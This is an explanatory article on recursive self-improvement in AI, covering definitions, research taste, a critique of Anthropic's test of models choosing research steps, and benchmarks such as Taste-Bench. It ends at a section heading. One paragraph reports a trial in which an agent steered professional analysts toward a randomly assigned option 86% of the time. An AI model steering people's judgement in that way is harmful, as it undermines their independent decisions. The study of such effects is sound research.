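# Recursive self-improvement in AI development: can models choose research steps and design their successors?

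## What recursive self-improvement means and which parts of research it requires

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a better successor, which is in turn better at building the next one. The successor may be a new model or the same model with new software around it. For decades, the idea was discussed mostly by mathematicians and philosophers. It is now a practical goal at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because their models write much of the code and run many of the experiments used to develop the next models. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

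### What makes an improvement recursive

Many systems improve without improving recursively. A language model gets better when its developer trains it for longer or on more data, but the extra training doesn't change the developer's methods. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives a hardware example, in which engineering a faster type of memory would count as recursive self-improvement but buying more memory would not. Even a model that produces its own training data may not improve recursively. In STaR, one of many methods surveyed in *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a model writes out chains of reasoning, a filter keeps the good ones, and the model trains on those. The model improves, but the procedure that people wrote for it stays the same.

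It is harder to say whether AI that helps people do AI research counts as recursive self-improvement. If a model lets engineers work faster, the next model arrives sooner and may help them more. Yampolskiy allowed for an "indirect" form of recursive self-improvement, in which software and human scientists work together, but doubted that giving computer scientists ever better tools counted as self-improvement, since the scientists themselves did not change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a broader definition. It includes research done by AI agents, people and automated evaluators together, provided that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for further gains, and reserves the phrase "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for systems that do most of the work with little human direction. On either view, AI doing a growing share of the research does not show that recursive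 self-improvement is under way.

Some programs improve only one component of a system. Automated machine learning (AutoML), for example, searches for better network designs and training settings, but *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that the part producing the revisions does not change. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. Applied to its own source code, it might gain about 20% in speed on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. The gains stop because running faster does not make the program better at optimizing.

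So the test is whether the improved system is better at making the next improvement. In Yampolskiy's words, it "gets better at getting better". Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, turn this into a formal definition with three moving parts. The policy *h* is what the system does on its tasks. The inductive bias *B* covers the choices that govern how it learns, such as which data to train on and what to reward. The update function *U* is the procedure that revises *B*. With *E* for new experience, *F* for feedback on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement, and *A* for the learning process that runs under the current *B*, one cycle looks like this:

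hₜ₊₁ = A(hₜ, Eₜ₊₁), under Bₜ

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

Ordinary training changes only *h*. AutoML also changes parts of *B*, using a fixed search rule. The recursion is in the second line, where *U* produces its own replacement.

Pu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. An agent is a language model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a code editor and a computer. If this agent adopts a standing instruction to run the tests first, *h* has changed. If it revises the rule that selects its training examples, so that more of them correct this mistake, *B* has changed and later versions will learn differently. *U* changes only if the agent replaces its procedure for revising such rules and goes on using the new one. For instance, it might replace a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a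 search over several candidate rules.

A change to *U* does not necessarily improve it. Pu and colleagues therefore ask for a controlled comparison, in which the old and new procedures each produce further updates under comparable conditions and the updates are judged against an outside standard. When a general-purpose language model does the improving, each better model becomes the new improver, but it may not pass this test. It could be far better at law or translation and no better at deciding which training method to try. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that a series of better agents does not establish that the ability to produce improvements has grown.

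### From Good's argument to company plans

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) set out the original argument, before there were any systems it could apply to. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

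Good's argument is short because he defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that beats people at everything, which includes designing machines. He leaves open how much better each machine would be than the last and how long each would take to build, and the modern dispute about acceleration starts from those questions. His argument is also of little help with systems that are excellent at some parts of research and poor at others, which is roughly what AI companies have in 2026. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge later quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

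*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 and 2007 writings on "seed AI" with giving recursive self-improvement its current meaning, in which a system becomes better at improving itself, as opposed to better at some task. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest version, the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite helps. As late as 2015, Yampolskiy described the subject as purely theoretical, with no known working example.

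By 2026 the phrase "recursive self-improvement" had entered company plans, and its meaning had loosened. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who called recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" a "present phenomenon". In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark meant something much stricter, a system that a person could tell to make a better version of itself and that would then do so without further help. The two views are compatible, since Hubinger is describing AI that speeds up AI research and Clark is describing a model that replaces the researchers. Headlines that use the phrase rarely show which meaning is intended. Efrati, in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*, reported that Google DeepMind's strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, regards recursive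 self-improvement as a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending.

People outside the companies disagree about whether the broad sense counts as recursive self-improvement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, found that some observers see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see something closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

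### How developers make a new model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To make a new one, developers gather and filter data, mostly text and code, and choose an architecture, the plan by which the parameters combine to turn input into output. They then train the model by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of a text, while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make its predictions slightly better. Post-training follows this long first phase. The model practises on conversations and tasks, and rewards for good answers guide further adjustments. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, on an international scientific assessment, notes that developers increasingly look for gains in post-training. Developers evaluate the model throughout and use the results to help decide whether it is good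 and safe enough to release.

Research can improve any of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how an idea makes its way into a finished model. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others. Because a full training run is very expensive, researchers try most ideas on small models first, but they still run short of experimental compute, which is the processor time used to run experiments, as distinct from the time models spend thinking.

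In tests of models as researchers, a scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and so turns it into an agent; some researchers call it a harness. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with each other or with people. A judge model is a language model that scores or compares the output of people or other models, usually because no simple program can. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, contrast judges with verifiers such as formal proof checkers, which offer a guarantee that judges lack. They surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that systems have improved themselves most convincingly where the checking was most reliable.

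### The steps of research, in a training run that keeps crashing

Suppose a training run crashes a few hours after every start. Someone has to choose which problem to solve. The team could look for the cause, or it could go back to last week's software and continue training.

Suppose the team decides to look for the cause of the crash. An engineer suspects a corrupted stretch of data and proposes an experiment in which the team restarts from the last saved copy of the model and skips that stretch. Implementing the experiment means writing the code for it, and running it means occupying some chips for a few hours. The team then has to interpret the result. If the run crashes again at the same point, the data probably weren't the cause. If it doesn't crash, the data may be the cause, or the fault may be intermittent, and one clean run can't settle which. The team then has to choose whether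 to repeat this experiment, test another possible cause, or go back to the old software.

Anthropic reports a real case much like this. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with an estimated two to three days of ordinary work. Claude carried out nearly the whole loop. The engineer chose the problem, but that was probably easy with so many jobs failing. A crash is also easy to check, since it either happens or it does not. It is much harder to tell whether a new training method will still help on a model a hundred times larger, and much of AI research is more like that.

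Toner and colleagues divide AI research by job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate compute, while research engineers write code, monitor runs, fix bugs and build datasets. OpenAI sorts its researchers' use of agents into six phases that it took from the research organisation Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Both schemes distinguish carrying out an experiment from judging which experiments are worth running, and that distinction matters more than the exact categories.

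### Research taste

Researchers call that judgement research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile problems and informative experiments and to draw the right conclusions from results. Anthropic's list includes knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

Research taste has levels, which differ mainly in how much someone else has already decided. The broadest choice is a field of work, such as whether to spend the next year on cheaper training or safer models. Within a field, a researcher chooses problems, such as whether a recurring crash deserves a week of attention. Once the problem is chosen, the researcher still needs experimental taste, the skill of designing and interpreting experiments, including choosing which setting to test first. Anthropic describes the same levels in its employees' careers. New staff do assigned tasks, such as fixing a broken export button.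 With experience, they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the approach themselves. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

The levels also differ in how soon anyone learns whether a choice was good. Researchers can often tell within hours whether an experiment was a good choice, but a choice of field may take years to assess, and nobody goes back to try the alternative. Experimental taste is therefore much easier to test than problem choice, and a good score on experimental taste is weak evidence of good problem choice. Chen and colleagues find a similar split within the "direction-setting" that keeps people in the loop. Better verifiers can help check whether a result is good, but they do not help choose what to evaluate in the first place.

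Poor research taste wastes compute at every level. If one researcher needs five experiments to find the cause of a crash and a colleague needs only one of the same size, the first uses five times as much experimental compute to get the same answer.

In the strict sense, recursive self-improvement requires models to carry out every step of research, including choosing the problems. Models are furthest along in execution. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. OpenAI wrote in September that people still decided its research priorities, which ideas to pursue, and whether to scale up, delay or release a system.

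People disagree about how much taste a self-improving system would need. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network architecture behind today's leading models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, a system with good experimental taste and only modest judgement about which problems to choose could do most of the work. That is plausible as a claim about the amount of work, but less clearly right about its value, because a few early choices of direction can decide whether months of well-run experiments were worth running. A system that depends on people to choose its problems also would not be improving itself independently, however fast it solved them.

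## Anthropic's test of the next step in real research sessions

Finding out why a training run keeps crashing takes a series of small decisions, and a researcher who gets one wrong may lose an afternoon before noticing. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported a test of whether its models would have made better decisions than its own researchers had made during their work. A person had already chosen the problem in every case, so this is a test of experimental taste.

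Anthropic picked moments where the researcher's choice of next step had room for improvement. At those moments, Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model in April 2026, proposed a better step than the researcher 64% of the time. Anthropic reports in a footnote that when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' proposals were better only about 20% of the time.

### How the test worked

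In sessions from January to March 2026, researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for open-ended investigations, such as tracing repeated crashes in a training run or explaining a model's low benchmark score. From each session Anthropic picked out a detour, a point where the researcher went in an unhelpful direction and only later got back on track. It showed a model only the work from before the detour and asked what the model would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step.

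Suppose a researcher suspects that corrupted data caused a crash, spends four hours testing that idea, and later finds that the cause was a faulty setting. The model under test is given the record up to the point where the researcher started checking the data. If the model proposes checking the settings one by one, the judge will probably prefer its answer, because the judge has information about the actual cause. If the model also proposes checking the data, the judge has to compare details, such as which check would be quicker.

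The result is a hindsight label, a judgment of an earlier decision based on what happened later in the recorded work. Hindsight labels are attractive because research decisions have no established correct answers to check against. Experts might well disagree at the time about what to do, and the rest of the session gives the judge firmer evidence than opinion. However, the session shows only what followed from the researcher's choice, not what would have followed from a different one.

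### Results on the detours

Anthropic used 129 of these moments. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice in 51% of them (about 66), and the newer Mythos Preview did so in 64% (about 83).

The essay's chart covers nine models: Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The text gives percentages only for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. In a post on X, which the news aggregator PulseAugur reproduced, Anthropic added that the figure was 22% "in 2024". Anthropic did not name the model, but Claude 3 Haiku is the only one in the chart from that year.

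The rise from 22% to 64% is partly due to model size, since it compares a Haiku model, from Anthropic's smallest line, with a very large one. Claude 3 Opus, the largest model of the same 2024 generation, would presumably have done better than Haiku, but it is not in the chart. Comparing Opus 4.5 with Mythos Preview is fairer because each was Anthropic's best model at the time.

The judge preferred the weak model's proposal to the researcher's step only 22% of the time, even though the researcher's step had led to a detour. Most of these detours must therefore have started from a fairly reasonable idea, and a model can't get a high score just by proposing something different.

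The chart also has a line that Anthropic calls the practical ceiling. It shows the result for an "ideal" answer, written by a model that could see the whole session, including the ending. The line is there because at some moments there may be no step that the judge would clearly prefer to the researcher's, so even excellent judgement might not win every time. But the ceiling is an odd target, because the model and the judge both know how the session ended and are likely to agree for that reason alone. Someone choosing at the time couldn't be expected to reach the line, however good their judgement. The gap between Mythos Preview and the ceiling is therefore due partly to a lack of judgement and partly to a lack of information that nobody had yet.

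Chance also affects these results, because there were only 129 cases. The 95% margin of error on 64% is about 8 percentage points, giving a range of roughly 56% to 72%. For Opus 4.5 the range is about 42% to 60%, so its choices could have been somewhat worse or somewhat better than the researchers' at these moments. These margins assume that the cases are independent. If a few researchers or stubborn bugs account for many of the sessions, the uncertainty is larger.

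### The moments where the researcher was right

Anthropic ran the same test on a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in about 20% of them (roughly 25), with a margin of error of about 7 points.

Anthropic presents this as a check on the judge, but it is just as important for the comparison between models and people. A model that took over a research session would have to make all the decisions, including those that the researcher would have made well. How it would do overall depends on how common detours are. Let *p* be the share of all moments that resemble the 129 detours, and suppose that the rest resemble the 127 strong moments. The model then has the better step in this share of all moments:

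0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

This exceeds one half only when *p* is greater than 0.30/0.44, or about 0.68. The model would therefore outperform the researchers only if they took a detour at more than two thirds of their decisions.

| Detours as a share of all moments | Moments where the model has the better step |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 68% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% |

This is an illustration, not an estimate, because neither set is a random sample of what researchers do. Anthropic does not report how often its researchers take detours. Many decisions are probably neither detours nor especially strong moves, and neither percentage applies to those. The 20% is for "the models", without a breakdown, so Mythos Preview may have done better or worse. Sampling error alone moves the break-even point a long way. Detours would have to make up about 51% of moments at the top of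 both ranges (72% and 27%), and about 86% at the bottom of both (56% and 13%).

The calculation also gives every decision equal weight, which may understate the model's usefulness. If a detour wastes two days and a slightly worse step elsewhere wastes ten minutes, a model could do worse in most of the comparisons and still save time overall. Anthropic published no figures on how much time each choice lost or would have saved.

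Another problem with comparing 64% to 50% is that even a colleague exactly as good as the researcher would win more than half the time on moments picked because the researcher did badly. Suppose two researchers are equally skilled and the quality of their ideas varies at random from one moment to the next. When the first researcher's idea falls in the lower half of their usual range, the second researcher's idea will be better 75% of the time. When it falls in the upper half, the second researcher's idea will be better only 25% of the time, which brings the average over all moments to 50%.

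In this simple model, an equal colleague would score slightly higher than Mythos Preview's 64% on the detours and 20% on the strong moments, so 50% is the wrong pass mark. This doesn't show that Mythos Preview is the worse researcher, because the real cutoffs are unknown and two people from the same team often make the same mistake, which would pull both of the colleague's scores towards 50%. The natural comparison would be a second Anthropic researcher, shown the same truncated record and asked the same question, but Anthropic reported no such result.

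Anthropic is open about most of this. It wrote that the test "isn't a like-for-like comparison between model and human judgement" and that it had picked the moments deliberately. In a post on X, Anthropic described the sessions as ones where a researcher "took a wrong turn" and said that Mythos Preview "improved on humans 64% of the time", but it did not mention the 20%. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, described the result as showing how often models can correct course when people make mistakes. That describes the 129 moments well, as long as readers remember that somebody had already found the mistakes.

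### A Claude judging Claude

A judge model may favour answers that resemble its own in style or ideas. In this test, a version of Claude compared steps proposed by versions of Claude with instructions a person had typed mid-task. A model's carefully explained plan could look better than a terse human instruction even if both proposed the same step. Anthropic did not say which Claude was the judge, or whether it rewrote the two steps in a common format before comparing them.

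The judge did not simply prefer Claude, since the researcher won about 80% of the comparisons on the strong moments. These results also give a rough upper limit on the bias. If the judge wrongly turned a fixed fraction of the model's losses into wins, that fraction could be at most 20%, because at 20% all of the model's wins on the strong moments would be judging errors. Removing a bias of that size from the detours would lower Mythos Preview's score from 64% to 55%. This assumes that the bias is equally strong in both sets, but a judge's preferences probably matter more when the two options are close, which may happen more often on the detours.

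The strong moments help much less against a bias in favour of steps that turned out well. The judge can see that the researcher's step led to a detour in one set and that the session went well in the other. People who know how a decision ended tend to overestimate how foreseeable the outcome was, and a model trained on human writing may well have the same bias. Such a judge would treat the researchers too harshly in the 129 detours and too leniently in the 127 strong moments. Both published figures would then be exaggerated in opposite directions, and the contrast between them would look the same as it does now.

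Experts who had not seen the ending, or a model from another company, could repeat the comparisons to help show how far the result depends on hindsight and how far on the judge's preference for Claude's answers. Anthropic did not report such a comparison, nor does it explain in the essay who or what chose the moments. If a Claude model also decided which steps counted as detours, then models of the same family selected the researcher's mistakes, proposed the corrections and approved them.

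### Suggestions that nobody carried out

The judge could read about the consequences of the researcher's step but not the model's, because nobody restored the session to the point of the cut and let the model carry out its proposal.

The most serious weakness of the test is probably that nobody carries out the model's proposed step, so the judge has to guess how it would have gone. In the crashing run, for example, the model might propose reinstalling last week's software and adding the changes back one at a time. The plan sounds sensible, and the judge, who knows how the session ended, can see that it should eventually reach the faulty setting. But the old software might no longer work with the current data, or each restart might take three hours, making the researcher's detour quicker. The record shows the obstacles that the researcher's step met, but few of those that the model's step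 would have met.

The judge can also underrate a good proposal. A model may suggest something better than anything tried in the session, such as an experiment that would have found the cause in ten minutes. If the researcher never tried anything similar, the record has no evidence that the proposal would have worked, and the judge may prefer a weaker one that resembles the eventual solution. Hindsight labels work best when the model's idea overlaps with something the researcher later tried.

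Even if the test's verdict on one step is accurate, it leaves out most of an investigation. After proposing a first step, a model has to interpret the results and choose again. The researchers in these sessions took a wrong turn, but they recovered by noticing a problem and abandoning an idea they had already spent time on. The test does not measure whether a model would do the same. It also starts each model from a position that a person had reached, with that person's experiments and notes to build on. A model working alone would soon face situations created by its own earlier choices, and some of these would be worse than the ones in the test.

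A stronger test would carry out both choices. Anthropic could restart a sample of sessions from the cut, let a model continue with the same tools and compute, and compare how long it takes to find the cause. That would be much more expensive than asking for one answer, and some sessions would be hard to recreate months later. TasteVal, a test from October 2026 in which models and experts direct the same experiments, carries out the choices, while Taste-Bench only asks models to choose between given options.

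### What the researcher knew and the model did not

The researcher and the model also worked under different conditions. The researcher was in the middle of a working day, probably with other jobs running and a reason to hurry, and had no warning that this decision would matter more than earlier ones. The model was given a tidy record and asked only what it would do next. Researchers rarely get such a good chance to stop and think, so some of the model's advantage on the detours may come simply from being asked. A fairer comparison would give a researcher the same chance.

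On the other hand, the researcher knew things that were not in the session, such as what a colleague had tried the week before or which chips would be free that evening. Some apparent detours may have had a purpose that neither the model nor the judge could see. For example, a researcher might check the data first because three other teams were about to use it. The test is unfair to the researcher when it counts such a step as a detour. It is also unfair to the model when the researcher chose a strong step using information the model didn't have.

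The researchers' choices may also have been partly Claude's, because these were Claude Code sessions in which a version of Claude had been commenting, proposing and interpreting. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The agent was randomly assigned an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. The trial concerned statistics, and Anthropic's own researchers may be harder to sway. But if some of the detours began with Claude's advice, the June test partly measured whether a newer Claude gives better advice than the one in the session.

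People had also found and framed the problem before the test began, and a model that pursues questions well may still be poor at finding them. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Political economy differs greatly from debugging a training run, but the result is a reason not to treat the 64% as evidence of how well models choose problems.

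### Reading the result as a trend

Anthropic uses the researcher's choice as a fixed baseline for comparing models over time, so its case for the test doesn't depend on the model being better than the researcher. All the models face the same moments, so if these are unrepresentative, they are equally so for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic also argues that the moments are realistic and hard, with no obvious right answer, and that everyday research is largely a series of such decisions. It calls the rise from 51% to 64% an "early signal" that models are getting better at the judgement calls that AI research depends on.

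The difference between models' scores is a much better argument than the 64% alone. Selecting the researchers' weaker moments raises every model's score, as do the researcher's haste and the judge's knowledge that the detour went badly. Most of these effects cancel out when one model's score is subtracted from another's. Chance can't explain the gap between 22% and 64% either.

The gain between November and April is less certain. If the two results came from separate samples, the 13-point difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points, making it barely distinguishable from no change. Because both models were tested on the same 129 moments, a case-by-case comparison would probably be more precise, but it requires knowing how often one model won where the other lost, and Anthropic published only the totals. If the scores of the other models in the chart rise steadily with each release,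 that supports a real gain, though those models were tested on the same 129 moments and scored by the same judge.

Some biases could also differ between models. A judge might score the newest models higher because their writing and reasoning are most like its own. The sessions took place after the release of Opus 4.5 but before April, so a newer model's training data might include later documents about the same software faults. Anthropic doesn't mention checking for this. Even a small leak would matter, because the difference between the two models is only about 17 moments.

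Another possibility is that newer models have become more willing to disagree with the researcher, which would raise the detour score without any improvement in judgement. A model that nearly always recommended stopping and going back to the last version that worked would often be right on a set made up entirely of detours, but on the strong moments it would interrupt work that was going well. If this explains the trend, models that score higher on the detours should score lower on the strong moments. Readers can't check this because Anthropic gives only a single figure of about 20% for all the models. Separate figures for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview would be easy to publish and would make the trend far more convincing, especially if scores had risen on both sets.

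Anthropic does not appear to have published a repeat of the test with a newer model. A later proposal from its Institute, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, describes three measurements for tracking that pace from outside, and the next-step test is not one of them. They cover how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of agents, and how the company allocates its compute. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested a different kind of judgement, the choice between safety research proposals, and found that the newer Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers less often than other researchers did.

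The next month, in the system card, the report released with Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still rated the model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". That rating covers the whole job, so it is compatible with further progress on single steps.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the test because the sessions are internal. Giving an outside evaluator wider access has not yet settled the question publicly either. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR reported that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers.

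## Benchmarks that ask models to choose between two given options

In Anthropic's test, a judge model had to compare a step the researcher had taken with one that nobody had carried out. Other benchmarks don't need a judge because they give the model two options and mark its choice against an answer key, but then the difficulty is in producing the answer key.

Research decisions rarely have an agreed right answer, so these benchmarks use substitutes. Taste-Bench uses the recorded results of AI agents' work, TASTE uses the preferences of experienced researchers, and TastyBench uses how quickly published papers gathered citations. The meaning of a high score depends largely on which substitute the benchmark uses.

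### Decision forks

In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built Taste-Bench from records of agents working on long tasks. They looked for decision forks, points in a record where more than one direction was open and one of them led to a better outcome. The model under test gets the task, the work up to the fork and a short description of two directions, but nothing that came later.

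In one question, an agent has to repair a language model with a damaged embedding table, the part that turns words into numbers. The damage has raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, from about 2.55 to 10.5. The agent has noticed that the numbers in the table look too small. It could try a finer range of scaling factors or retrain only the table on text. The attempt that retrained the table reduced the loss to 7.38, while the attempt that continued scaling only reduced it to 10.15, even though scaling looks like the natural next step.

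Pan and colleagues define the right answer with a simple formula. Let *Eᵢ* be the evidence that direction *i* produced, such as test results, and let *U* turn that evidence into a score. The right answer *y* is the direction with the higher score:

y = arg max U(Eᵢ), for i = 1, 2

Someone with good judgement would pick the direction with the higher expected score, given what the agent knew when the two directions split. The answer key contains only the score each direction happened to get, so a sensible choice that turned out worse is marked wrong.

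Some of the forks come from parallel attempts at the same task, where one attempt passed and another failed. GPT-5.6 Sol read both records and looked for a decision that explained the difference. This method can find mistakes that the failing agent never noticed.

The other forks come from single runs in which an agent committed to one approach, ran into a failure and finished the task with another. The abandoned approach becomes the wrong answer. This is close to Anthropic's method, with the advantage that the agent tried both options. However, it tried the second only after learning from the failure of the first, so the record doesn't quite show how the second would have gone if the agent had chosen it at the fork.

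The engineering forks come from 2,677 runs by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects. Pan and colleagues took the AI research forks from 1,132 runs published by METR, which cover 47 tasks with recorded scores. The agents in those runs were much older models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The AI research questions therefore test whether current models can avoid the mistakes of models one or two generations behind them.

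### The filters and the level of chance

GPT-5.6 Sol considered 4,657 candidate forks and rejected most of them, leaving 1,809. Four other models then screened the rest. They first saw only the two options, without the task or the earlier work, and Pan and colleagues dropped a question if all four chose correctly, because the wording had probably revealed the answer. This left 729 questions. The four models then read the full record, including the outcome, and Pan and colleagues kept a question only if all four agreed with the answer key. The final set has 502 questions, 390 on software engineering and 112 on AI research.

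The wording filter leaves Taste-Bench with unusually deceptive decisions, so its scores don't estimate how often a model chooses well in ordinary work. Among the engineering questions from parallel attempts, the four screening models picked the right option from its wording alone between 76% and 86% of the time before filtering, and between 35% and 64% afterwards. Some of the earlier success probably came from careless phrasing by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had access to the answers. But the more sensible-looking option is presumably also right more often in real work, and the filter removes many of the cases where it was right while keeping those where it was wrong.

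Many models favour an option because of its position, so Pan and colleagues asked every question twice, with the options swapped, and gave credit only if both answers were right. Random guessing therefore scores 25% on average, and always picking the first option scores zero.

The 25% figure is a low bar, though. A model that always picked the longer option would give the same answer in both orders, and it would score about 50% if length were unrelated to quality. So 50% is the more useful comparison for a model that rarely changes its answer when the options are swapped.

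### How well models chose

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score, 59.7%, with GPT-5.5 at 59.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 55.5%. These averages give the research and engineering questions equal weight. On the 112 research questions alone, Claude Opus 5 got 72 right, GPT-5.5 got 71 and GPT-5.6 Sol got 70, which is effectively a tie.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer in both orders on 448 of the 502 questions, and 292 of those answers (65%) were right. So it has some ability to tell the options apart, but it chose the losing direction in both orders on the other 156.

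The engineering detours were the hardest group. Claude Opus 5 got about 94 of these 266 questions right in both orders. It changed its answer with the order on only 51 questions across the whole benchmark, so it must have picked the abandoned approach both times on at least 121 of the detours. Choosing at random and keeping the same answer in both orders would have got about half of them right. The low score is less damning than it seems because each question comes from a case where a capable agent found the wrong option attractive, and a second capable model is likely to do the same.

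Scores also depended heavily on when the deciding evidence appeared. GPT-5.5 was given the right answer for each fork and labelled how far ahead someone would have to see before that answer was clearly justified.

| Where the deciding evidence appears | Questions | Mean score of 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is already in the record | 158 | 62.3% |
| Several hints in the record add up | 219 | 42.9% |
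| The next observation settles it | 56 | 31.5% |
| Settling it takes a completed check or more work | 69 | 21.0% |

Pan and colleagues conclude that answering well requires predicting later work, and that models are poor at it. The trend supports this, but GPT-5.5's labels make it steeper. GPT-5.5 would tend to put a fork in the last row when it could find no good argument for the right answer in the record, including when the record favoured the wrong option. In those cases, a person with excellent judgement might also choose wrongly. If GPT-5.6 Sol was as consistent here as elsewhere, it picked the losing option both times on about two thirds of the 69 questions, which looks more like being misled than guessing.

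Pan and colleagues ran two models at three levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not help much. From the lowest level to the highest, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 0.2 points and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rose by 2.2, both within the margin of error. The models already reasoned longest on the forks where they did worst. The only hint of a benefit came on the research questions, where Luna's correct answers rose from 49 to 61.

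A likely reason is that the models lack information. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports a related experiment in which models predicted the results of proposed changes to AI systems, using more than 2,600 records of real experiments. Giving a model knowledge from earlier experiments could improve its ranking of the options more than switching to another model or raising its reasoning effort. If that holds more widely, some of what people call research taste is memory of what has already been tried, and a model might choose much better with access to a company's old experiments.

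Pan and colleagues also checked whether Taste-Bench measures the same thing as ordinary coding benchmarks. Across 11 models, its scores had a correlation of 0.63 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The correlation was only 0.37 for Taste-Bench's engineering questions, which should be the most similar to those tasks. With so few models, the 95% interval for the 0.63 figure runs from 0.04 to 0.89, so it is too early to say that choosing well and finishing tasks are separate skills.

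Taste-Bench has no human score, so it can't show whether models or researchers choose better. Two people reviewed 100 questions, including 30 that the filters had removed. For each question, they chose an option, then read what had happened and judged which decision was better. Their final verdicts agreed with the answer key in 170 of the 172 cases where they gave a clear one, which is good evidence that the key matches the records. Pan and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers' first choices were right, which would have given a preliminary human baseline.

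A model on Taste-Bench also never has to think of the right option, because it is one of the two given. *rTaste* (2026) comes closer to independent work, because its agents wrote their own five small experiments, predicted the results and ranked the experiments before running any. It found no evidence that an agent's top-ranked experiment was better than the one it had written first.

### Training a model on hindsight

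Because the answer key comes from recorded work, it can also be used for training. Pan and colleagues made two copies of Qwen3.6-27B, a teacher and a student. The teacher received each question with the right answer and wrote out reasoning that led to it. The student received only the question and was trained to reason more like the teacher. On engineering questions from tasks it had not trained on, the student's score rose from 30.0% to 47.9%, which put this fairly small model level with GLM-5.2 and slightly above Claude Opus 5 on the same questions.

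Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the benchmark. Each student trained on about 150 questions in which the attractive option lost unusually often, so it could have learned to avoid attractive options. That habit would also raise its score on the test questions, which were selected with the same filters.

Pan and colleagues therefore tested the student as an adviser. For 41 programming tasks outside its training set, the student chose a direction at each known fork, and they gave its choices as notes to another agent. That agent completed 14.6% of the tasks without notes, 33.7% with the student's notes and 39.0% with notes that had the right answer at every fork.

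More than doubling the success rate is impressive, but the notes contained more than the student's judgement. The forks came from earlier runs on the same tasks, so the agent could see from the notes where previous attempts had gone wrong. In new research, nobody has a list of the forks in advance. The notes also included an instruction to test the work before submitting it. Pan and colleagues did not try notes from the untrained model, which would have shown how much the training contributed.

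### TASTE and the preferences of researchers

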